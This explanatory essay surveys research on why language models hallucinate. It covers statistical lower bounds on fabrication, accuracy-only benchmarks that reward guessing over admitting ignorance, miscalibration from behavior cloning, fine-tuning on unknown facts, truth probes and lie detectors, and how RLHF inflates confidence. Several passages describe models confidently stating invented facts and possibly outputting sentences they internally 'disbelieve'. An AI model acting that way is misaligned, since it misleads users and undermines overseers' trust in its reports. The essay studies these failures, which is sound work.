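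A calibrated model's output has to reflect this. Calibration here means that if we group factoids by how likely the model is to produce them, each group makes up about the same share of the model's output as of human text. So roughly a fifth of what the model produces should be factoids that weren't in its training text. But the model can't distinguish the true unseen factoids from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that fifth is false.

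The simplest form of the result holds with a probability of at least 99%, where *n* is the number of training documents:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*.

Suppose a model trains on a million documents, 20% of the facts appear once, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. The third term is then 0.03 percentage points and the last is 0.7 points, so a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate at least 19.3% of the time.

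The number of facts a model has seen only once matters because it indicates how much the model hasn't seen at all. The result doesn't imply that models get those facts wrong, since a model may have memorised all of them.

Kalai and Vempala make the idealised assumptions that each document contains at most one factoid, that the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change, and that none of them contains an error. Their most important assumption is that there are no patterns to exploit, so that after training, every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true. This assumption fails for somebody who eats the same lunch every day, because a model could learn to predict that person's lunch correctly.

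The 2023 formula is also weak for birthdays. Each right date has only 364 wrong ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. The formula guarantees nothing unless more than 82% of the facts appear only once.

The statistical argument doesn't explain invented citations either, although these are among the best-known fabrications. Most published articles appear many times in a large collection of text, since even an uncited paper is usually listed on its author's website and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references, and suggest that it may lack the capacity to store them all. They also see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rules. Making up a court case or getting a sum wrong is therefore further from what a model's training favours than making up a birthday.

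Kalai and Vempala also proved a version of their theory with weaker assumptions, in which one of the error terms grows with the number of training documents. *Innovation* (2026) shows that this bound becomes vacuous once there are enough documents relative to the number of unseen factoids, and derives additional lower bounds. Kalai and Vempala's definition of a fact is another limitation. It includes only statements that have some chance of appearing in human text, so a true statement that nobody would ever write counts as a hallucination. This makes little difference when false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

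Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared only once. They then made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This halved hallucinations in some cases and worked best where one-off facts were common. The result fits the theory, under which a model can hallucinate less if it is less well calibrated.

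### Why producing true statements is harder than recognising them

Kalai and colleagues later derived a more general result by comparing two tasks. The first is to produce a true statement. The second is to classify a statement as valid or as an error, when half the test items are valid and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can be used as a rough classifier for the second task. If there are |E| possible errors, we count the model as accepting a statement when it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as rejecting it otherwise.

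For any base model trained on text without errors,

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. More exactly, δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that consists of accepted statements and the share of human text that consists of those same statements.

A model can misclassify statements by accepting false ones or by rejecting true ones. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a fairly high probability, so it will also tend to produce it. If it rejects a large share of what people write and is calibrated, then about the same share of its own output must be low-probability statements. Most of those are false, because there are far more false statements than true ones.

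The birthday example shows how tight the formula's bound can be. If we leave out "I don't know", there is one valid date and 364 errors. A model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 classifies them all as errors, because 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364. It is right about the errors and wrong about the valid date, so its misclassification rate is one half. It classifies no date as valid, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

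Training text that contains plenty of "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues proved a version of the one-off result that allows for such answers and for questions put to the model. With *N* training examples and at least |E| wrong answers to each question, and again with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ share of examples seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

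If a model is trained on 100 million birthday examples, 20% of which appear only once, it will have an error rate of at least 18.0% if it is calibrated. One calibrated method would have an error rate of about 20.1%, so a model can't do much better than that without giving up calibration.

A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never be wrong, and the theory allows for such a model. But if people give that answer only 1% of the time, δ is 0.99. Kalai and colleagues show that training would push the model away from this behavior, because δ is also the rate at which the log loss changes when we slightly scale the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together. If δ isn't zero, some such adjustment lowers the loss, and training tends to make that adjustment.

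So they think hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answered questions from a database, used a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise output "I don't know" would not hallucinate, but it would predict human text poorly.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues also ask why finished chatbots still guess, even though developers try to reduce fabrication after pretraining. They blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers only as right or wrong.

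*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy score was slightly lower.

They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and declining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer if it is more than 75% sure. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple method for reducing fabrication, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers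 disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would not use it. When the questions included the scoring rule, the method improved the score at every penalty. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by never answering.

This is good evidence that ordinary tests discourage a useful remedy. It is weaker evidence about how much the tests contribute to fabrication in practice, since the experiment didn't train any models. Test scores also can't explain why a base model guesses, because they play no part in next-token prediction. The model guesses because it was trained to imitate text, and the tests give developers a reason not to correct this.

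### When the writer knows more than the model

In both the birthday example and the "Thursday" headline, the writer had information that the model lacks. Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, argues that this gap causes systematic errors whenever a system learns by copying experts.

One of Gao's examples is a person who is good at mental arithmetic and so rarely pays the small fee to use a calculator. A model that imitates this person will use the calculator just as rarely, even if it is much worse at arithmetic. It then has to fill in the answer itself and will continue as confidently as the person did. It gives no signal that anything is missing, which Gao considers the worst part.

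A line of probability theory shows why. If *h* is what the writer knew and *x* is what they wrote, then

P(*x*) = Σ P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*).

Sampling from the left-hand side is equivalent to picking an *h* at random and then writing as someone who knew *h* would. For the birthday, this means picking one of 365 dates and stating it the way a biographer who had checked it would.

Gao says that imitation doesn't encourage calibration, whereas Kalai and colleagues say that it produces calibration. Gao is talking about the model's wording, and Kalai and colleagues are talking about its probabilities. The probabilities are calibrated, since the model gives each date a probability of 1/365 and each is correct about that often. The sentence it produces isn't calibrated, because it is worded with the confidence of a writer who knew the date.

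The model can also be more capable than the person it imitates. A model that is better at arithmetic than the person would still pay for the calculator, ignore what it could have worked out itself, and act only on what the person would have known. Gao thinks this is wasteful but usually less dangerous.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) identifies a further problem, which appears when a model has to continue from its own guess. Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of what the expert did, but the records don't mention what the expert knew. In the records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

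Now the model has to choose a box itself, and it can only pick one of the two at random. But in every record it learned from, the opened box held the prize. So if it opens box 1, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, when the real chance is 50%. It treats its own guess as evidence of where the prize is, as if the expert had made the choice. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

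The same thing can happen in text. Once a program has sampled "14 March", the model continues the text as if a biographer had written the date. It may then add that the woman was a Pisces, or calculate her age when she married. These details agree with each other and make the passage more convincing, but they all depend on one randomly sampled date.

Ortega and colleagues show that the delusion disappears if the model treats its own choices differently from what it observes. In their notation, the model should use P(prize location | do(choice)), which equals its estimate before choosing, instead of P(prize location | choice). Ordinary next-token prediction does not make this distinction, because a token from the model and a token from a person look the same in the text. The delusion also disappears if the model can see whatever the expert saw.

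More training would not help a model pick the right box. Nothing in the text before the choice reveals where the prize is, so even an ideal imitator would open the wrong box half the time and expect a prize. Some falsehoods that look like imperfect imitation therefore come from a system that imitates the words perfectly but lacks what the writer knew. Human text does give Kalai's birthday, so a model that had seen enough text would get the date right.

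### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

Several researchers, including Gao, suspected that this mismatch would cause trouble when developers train a base model further on worked examples. If people write answers containing facts the model hasn't learned, training may teach it to state things it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They asked the model each question many times, with different example questions before it, and labelled the fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then trained copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested them on other questions.

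The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and did worse on the test as they learned them. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned),

where both quantities are shares of all the training examples. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned the majority of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. When training on unknown facts alone continued to the end, accuracy on questions that the original model had always answered correctly was only 56%, compared with 96% if training stopped early.

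A later experiment supports an explanation other than the apparent one, that the model is learning to bluff. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught models which countries invented places were in. Some places had names like Bergadena, which resemble real ones, and others had random codes. If the models were learning a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should have lowered their accuracy on real places by similar amounts. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered it by up to 39 percentage points, and the codes by between 0 and 4.

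Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts mostly interfere with similar old ones. A model that learns that Bergadena is in Greece becomes more likely to say that Milan is in Greece too. In their main experiment, penalising the model for drifting from its earlier predictions reduced the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

That is strong evidence against bluffing as the main cause of the errors measured. But the experiment covered only questions that the model had answered correctly before. It leaves open whether the model becomes less willing to admit ignorance on questions it could never answer, which is the concern with invented birthdays.

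### Copying the manner without the knowledge

Style is much easier to copy than knowledge, because the same style recurs in every example. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training smaller models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, to predict ChatGPT's side of conversations that people had posted online.

In blind comparisons, paid raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the copies did worse than the base models they came from.

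| Model | Score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| Base model, 13 billion parameters | 20 |
| After imitating ChatGPT's conversations | 15 |
| After imitating ChatGPT on similar factual questions | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

Meanwhile, the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. In one example, a copy explained the difference between two machine learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but the explanation was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues say that raters without expertise or time to check can easily miss such errors.

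The original here was a chatbot, so the experiment is weak evidence about the tone a model picks up from ordinary human text. It does show that a copy with less knowledge than the original can learn the manner of an informed answer from a few thousand examples, though not most of the information. But imitation can improve accuracy considerably when the examples are about the kind of fact on the test, as the third row of the table shows.

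### Which of these errors shrink with scale

Some fabrications occur because a model is too simple for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, which were once standard and predict each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model can't use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because the word is too far back. On a balanced set of such sentences, it must be wrong at least half the time. Modern models do not have this problem.

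Larger models should also make fewer errors about facts that people often repeat, because they can store more of those facts. Gudibande and colleagues found that using a larger base model improved accuracy where adding more imitation data did not. Capital cities are facts of this kind, and Kalai and colleagues note that language models rarely get them wrong. A real base model would therefore probably do much better than the invented one in the Canberra example.

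Errors about facts that appear only once are harder to reduce by adding more text. A bigger collection covers more people's birthdays, but it also mentions more people. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows. If that holds for facts on the web, a calibrated base model would keep inventing such details at a similar rate, though about more obscure subjects. At any scale, a model can't learn information that never reaches the text, such as which box holds the prize, or solve problems too hard for any computer, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message.

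Results from finished chatbots suggest that knowing more doesn't by itself stop a model from guessing. The website Live in the Future reports that in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a record on a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, answering 57% of the questions correctly, but had a hallucination rate of 86%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the second must be a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. That would mean it answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered only about 6%. This report is second-hand, and the model had a great deal of training after it learned to imitate text, so the result doesn't show what scale does to a pure imitator.

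Gao expected the mismatch between writer and model to persist even in models with far more knowledge than people have. The theory partly supports this. A model that output "I don't know" whenever it lacked information about someone's birthday would do so more often than the people it imitates, and the log loss penalises that in large and small models alike.

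## Whether purely imitative models keep track of truth

A base model that invents a birthday may still contain some sign that the date is a guess. Similarly, a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital when continuing a forum post may still contain some record that the capital is Canberra. Researchers have looked for such signs in models' output probabilities and internal activity.

### Calibration

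The first results were discouraging. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities of three early language models, T5, BART and GPT-2, were well calibrated on question answering. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

Two years later, larger models did much better. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, comparing the probability of each letter with how often that letter was right. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

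Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated about birthdays, even though it has no information about when anyone was born. To show that a model keeps track of truth, researchers also have to show that it gives higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether imitative models keep track of truth by having a model answer a question and then judge its own answer "True" or "False". With no examples in the prompt, the probability of "True" stayed close to 50% for most answers. With 20 worked examples, the model separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, code and a word-prediction test. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this advantage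 grew with model size. Nobody had trained these models to judge answers, so the ability came from imitation alone.

In a further experiment, the researchers went beyond imitation and trained the models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The prediction rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although this training had included no such articles.

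Such a score might only measure how hard a question is in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different text. The first model's average score was 46% on trivia questions that only it could answer and 41% on questions that only the second could answer. The second model's average was 48% on the questions that only it could answer and 41% on those that only the first could. So the scores contain a little information about what a particular model knows.

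### How imitation produces calibrated answers

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 among the evidence that base models usually give calibrated probabilities for the next token. They wanted to know whether the models are also calibrated about the meaning of a whole answer, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but begin with different tokens.

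The researchers put five answered questions before each new one, sampled 50 answers and grouped those that meant the same thing. If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, they took the model's confidence in that answer to be 70%. They tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones.

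Their explanation starts from the log loss. A model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them could reduce its average loss by about 0.02 nats by lowering its confidence to 60%. Training tends to produce improvements this simple, provided the model can determine its confidence before it starts to write. This requires only information about which answers it is likely to give, not which answer is right.

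The theory implies that calibration should fail when a model can't predict its own answer. It did fail on mathematics problems, where base models that reasoned step by step before answering were underconfident. On a set of school problems, a model's most common answer was nearly always right, though many of its 50 attempts gave a different answer. This underconfidence fits poorly with the view that such models bluff by design, at least before post-training.

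A more important limit here is that the theory concerns the answers that appear in text, which may be false. In the running example, the model gives Canberra 70%, which matches what people write. On a hundred questions like this, its most probable answer would be right every time, so its confidence would be too low. The experiments gave good results partly because a list of correctly answered questions usually continues with another correct answer. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say".

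### Why prediction might separate true from false

Knowing whether a text is reliable helps a model predict the rest of it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe the truth co-occurrence hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. For example, somebody who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat.

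They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events. About 2% of the events were labelled "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because the labels show whether an event happened, not whether the article's claim about it is true. If an article correctly reports that a meeting did not take place, the meeting counts as a "false" event even though the report is true.

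The main experiment used an artificial language. Each text had four tokens, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British": a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. Both attributes were correct in a share ρ of the texts and random in the rest.

A model that can tell which kind of text it is reading can be sure of the second attribute in the true texts. A model that can't tell has to hold some probability back for random attributes. This costs it −ln ρ in each true text and an extra −ln(1 − ρ) in each false one. When there are very many attributes, noticing the difference therefore lowers the average loss on the last token by

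−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

The gain is 0.69 nats when half the texts are true, but only 0.056 when 99% are. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small, one-layer network on the 99% version, and it still learned to separate true texts from false ones. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorised the correct attributes and predicted them even when the first half of a text was false. Its internal activity began to separate the two kinds of text only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, it stopped predicting a correct second attribute when the first had been wrong.

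The researchers could also see how the network did this. The network represents what it has read as a long list of numbers. Reading the subject "France" adds the memorised answer to the list, and reading the attribute that comes next subtracts the answer the text gives. If the two match, they largely cancel out. A standard step called normalisation then rescales every list to the same size. Because less is left over after a match, the rescaling enlarges the part that predicts the next attribute, which makes the prediction more confident than it would be after a mismatch.

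When every training text was true, the fully trained network never learned to distinguish true text from false, since doing so would not have improved its predictions. A developer who removed every falsehood from the training text might therefore get a model that hasn't learned to recognize one.

Real language models are far more complicated, but one behaved as the hypothesis predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model from Meta, simple statements about the languages people speak. After two false statements, the model assigned the correct next answer less than a quarter of the probability it did after two true ones. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity separated true statements from false ones more than 95% of the time. When the researchers shifted that activity in the direction associated with true statements, the probability of the correct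 answer tended to rise, even after false statements. So the model's internal distinction between true and false affects its output.

In the artificial language, the "true" attribute is only the one that most often follows a subject. If most of the texts had paired Australia with Sydney, the same mechanism would have treated "Sydney" as true and "Canberra" as a sign of an unreliable text.

### Imitating reliable and unreliable speakers

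Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, attribute the clustering to who is speaking. A newspaper and a medical agency cover different subjects, but both are usually accurate and write in similar ways. A model that groups such sources has learned a truthful "persona", which it can apply to a subject that one of the sources has never discussed.

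Their tests on a large model used Alpaca, which its developers had trained to follow instructions. Their evidence about pure imitators comes instead from a four-layer network that they trained from scratch to predict invented equations. Each equation names a speaker, and each arithmetic symbol has a "true" meaning and a "false" one. For example, a symbol's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so placing it between 3 and 2 gives either 5 or 1. Reliable speakers use the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and unreliable ones at most 20%.

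The network was then tested on speakers it had seen use only three of the four symbols. It predicted that those who had been reliable so far would use the true meaning of the fourth, and that those who had been unreliable would use the false one. It did not show this pattern when trained on a second version of the data, in which no group of speakers was reliable across all the symbols.

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the network computes both the true answer and the false one, or only one of them. Just before it produced an answer, they could read the true one from its internal activity 92% to 100% of the time and the false one 79% to 96% of the time, whichever kind of speaker it was imitating. For the answer to an unrelated calculation, the figures were at most 48% and 25%. The network apparently computes both answers and then outputs the one that suits the speaker.

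When the network imitates an unreliable speaker, it also computes the reliable speaker's answer. In this it resembles Yudkowsky's actress, who knows that her character is mistaken, more than somebody who repeats a mistake in good faith. But it also computes the unreliable speaker's answer when it imitates a reliable one. The researchers chose at random which meaning to call true, and nothing in the equations favours either. The network has learned what two groups say and who belongs to which, but only the researchers know which group's answers they called true.

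In real text, true statements have to be consistent with one another but mistakes don't, which might help a model keep track of truth. The invented equations lack this difference, so they can't show whether a model uses it.

### Signs that a name is familiar

A model that lacks any record of the truth could still have an internal signal that the record is missing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in the base versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can then see which words activate each component.

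The researchers first asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some components were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smaller model, one component responds to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The same two components distinguish the film *12 Angry Men* from an invented *20 Angry Men*. Names of songs released after the models' training also tended to activate the "unknown" component. The researchers found similar components in Llama 3.1 8B.

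Next-token prediction would produce this because a model that can tell which facts it has memorised predicts text better. Suppose a model has memorised the birthdays of half the people it reads about. If it can tell which half a name belongs to, it can assign full probability to the memorised dates and spread its probability evenly over the calendar for the rest, for an average loss of 2.95 nats. If it can't tell, it has to hedge on every birthday, and the average loss rises to about 3.6 nats.

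The signal also affects how the model retrieves facts. Certain parts of the network retrieve facts about a name by attending to it earlier in the text. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" component in the 2-billion-parameter model, those parts attended less to the name, even when it was famous.

The signal has much less effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. Asked to answer yes or no to "Are you sure you know" this player or film, Gemma 2 leaned towards yes even for unfamiliar names. Changing the components moved the answer in the expected direction, but only slightly. People seldom write and answer such a question about a name they have never heard, so learning to imitate them does little to connect the signal to the words "I don't know".

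### What probes find

Most of the evidence that models represent truth comes from probes. Researchers train these small classifiers to use a model's internal activity to predict whether the statement it has just read is true. A probe receives only this activity, so if its predictions are accurate, the activity must contain information that correlates with truth, though the model may be representing something other than truth.

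Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed how easily probing can go wrong. They trained probes on LLaMA 30b, a base model from Meta with 33 billion parameters, using simple statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. The probes did well on simple scientific facts outside their training data. The researchers then negated some of those facts, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

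| Layer of the model (of 60) | Plain facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% |

On negated facts, the probes scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Extra training on data that included the plain versions of the same facts and 550 negated statements about companies raised their accuracy only slightly above chance. Whatever the probes had found, it did not track truth when a statement was simply negated.

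Levinstein and Herrmann also tried a method that needs no labels. It looks for an internal feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth must. On LLaMA 30b, the resulting probes were right between 50% and 57% of the time, where 50% is the lowest possible score. Most had learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation, which also differs between the two sentences in every pair.

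Later work makes the failure look less general. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) traces part of the problem to the choice of layer, reporting that probes trained on plain statements get negated ones backwards in early layers but classify them well in middle layers. Levinstein and Herrmann had trained probes on only three late layers, so they may have missed the best ones.

Another worry is that probes succeed by picking up the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked a well-known 2023 result by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who reported that a single direction in a model's activity separates true statements from false ones. A classifier that saw only the words did little better than chance on most of the same statements. After training on comparisons of numbers, it scored 0.49 on Spanish translations, where chance is 0.5. Probes on models with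 13 and 70 billion parameters both scored 0.97, which wording can't explain. But the probes transferred much worse between statements that one number is larger than another and statements that one is smaller, scoring 0.07 and 0.55.

A probe can also miss information that is there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows a case in which a truth probe fails although a simple classifier could still recover the truth from the same activity. Results that aren't specific to base models are mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes carry over well between most kinds of truth but fail on flattering lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many lie detectors fail when a model plays someone with false beliefs. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) concludes that current lie detectors can't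 support confident claims about what models believe.

### True, or commonly said

Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection would apply even to better probes. Researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they are sure of, and most informed people accept nearly all of these. On such statements, a probe that detected whether each one is commonly believed or asserted in textbooks would score as well as one that detected whether it is true. The method without labels has the same weakness, because a probe for "true and commonly believed" would also give a statement and its negation opposite verdicts.

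A pure imitator may well track common belief instead of truth, since the log loss depends more directly on what people believe than on what is true. A good test would be to train a model only on books printed before 1950, when most geologists rejected continental drift. If a probe that worked well on settled facts also classified "The continents move" as true, the model would have gone beyond what its sources accepted.

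The distinction matters less for capital cities, because most people also know them only from reliable sources. A model that gives more weight to atlases than to travel forums relies on reliable sources in a similar way, as long as it can tell the two apart by more than their style.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four conditions for counting any of this as belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. The evidence that base models meet these conditions is strongest for accuracy about simple facts. There is also some evidence of use in Llama 3 8B. The trouble with negation counts against coherence, and the uneven transfer between subjects counts against uniformity. So if we allow that belief comes in degrees, we can reasonably say that some base models have beliefs about well-known facts, but not that they believe everything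 they output.

### Whether tracking the truth is caring about it

In 2022 Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model only models which words follow which, so its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether the words are true. Levinstein and Herrmann quote this argument and reply that an investor who cares only about her returns still has beliefs about companies, because she needs accurate ones to make money. Similarly, a predictor may need accurate beliefs to predict text well. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the inference from "trained to predict the next word" to "does not represent the world".

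They are right about the inference, and the experiments on Llama 3 8B suggest that at least one predictor has the sensitivity that Shanahan ruled out. Truth therefore probably does play a part in how a base model handles simple facts, contrary to what some critics say.

That doesn't yet answer the charge of bullshit, because bullshitters often know the truth. A minister may have read the unemployment figures and still choose his words entirely for their effect on the audience. He is still bullshitting, because what he knows makes no difference to what he says.

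A base model's information about what is true affects its output, but not always in the same direction. Knowing the truth makes an honest speaker more likely to state it and a liar less likely to. Llama 3 8B is more likely to give the correct answer when the text contains true statements, and less likely when it contains false ones. In the running example, a model that recognises its sources gives Canberra a probability of 98% in a reference book and 42% on the travel forum, and information about which answer is right may help it predict both sources.

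Truth affects what a purely imitative model does, but the model is indifferent to truth in the sense that it has no preference for it. Such a preference would raise the model's loss whenever it continued text by someone who was wrong, and nothing in this research suggests that the model has one. Similarly, an investor wants accurate beliefs about a company, but she will buy its shares if she expects its misleading advertisements to work.

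Frankfurt complained of "indifference", a lack of concern for the truth, so his defenders can fairly choose the second meaning, a lack of preference. But we also expect a court interpreter to have no preference. A good one notices when a witness contradicts himself and translates the contradiction faithfully. Unlike the minister, who ignores what he knows, the interpreter uses his knowledge to get somebody else's words right. A base model that tracks truth is more like the interpreter, so "bullshit" describes it less well than it would describe a model that tracked only style.

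The same evidence brings the model a step closer to lying, since a model that has recorded Canberra as Australia's capital but outputs "Sydney" may disbelieve its own sentence, as a liar does. Lying also requires making an assertion and intending it to be believed, and imitation training has no obvious way of producing either. So anyone who defends base models by pointing to what they know has to rely more heavily on the argument that nobody is speaking when a base model produces text.

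The familiarity signal is the hardest case for the view that a base model doesn't bullshit. Suppose that the model registers "Wilson Brown" as an unknown name and the program then prints a date of birth for him. A person who noticed that he didn't know the date but confidently gave one anyway would be bullshitting by almost anyone's standard. Unlike that person, the network responds to the signal. If it is working well, it spreads its probability over many possible dates, which is the right response to not knowing. Fisher asks whether relevant information constrains the output. In this case it constrains the probabilities but not the sampled sentence, which states a single date with no sign of doubt.

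## What training after imitation adds

A base model's training does not reward it for pleasing a reader or for being right. Post-training can reward both, so assistants get some of their faults from imitation and learn others afterwards.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from where it started. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the quantity that this training maximises, averaged over the model's answers:

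*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)].

Here *r* is the reward for answer *y* to question *x*, π is the model's current probability of giving that answer, π₀ is its probability before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best π is π₀ multiplied by *e* to the power *r*/β, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers sum to 1.

If the raters know Australia's capital and their choices give Canberra a reward of one and Sydney zero, then with β = 0.5, the model that gave Canberra 70% and Sydney 30% will give Sydney about 5%. More imitation of the same texts would never cause that drop. If the raters can't check the answer and prefer any definite answer to "I don't know", the same training rule will make a model that used to admit ignorance 20% of the time do so only 3% of the time.

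### Calibration after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 tested the model on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.007 to 0.074. Nakkiran and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning worsened calibration in other models too.

Rewarding only correct answers can make a model overconfident, so overconfidence after training doesn't show that the model has learned to bluff. Suppose a model answers a set of two-option questions, giving its more probable answer 70% each time, and that answer is right 70% of the time. If training gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the more probable answer earns 0.4 points more than the alternative on average. With a penalty of weight β = 0.5 for drifting from the original model, training raises that answer's probability to 84%,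 though it is still right only 70% of the time. With no penalty, the probability would go to 100%. Unlike the log loss, a point for each right answer is not a proper scoring rule, because the expected score isn't highest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right.

Poor calibration after post-training is weak evidence of bullshit. Kadavath and colleagues found that raising an assistant model's temperature largely restored its calibration. This suggests that the training had exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information behind it.

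### A shop assistant trained on satisfaction

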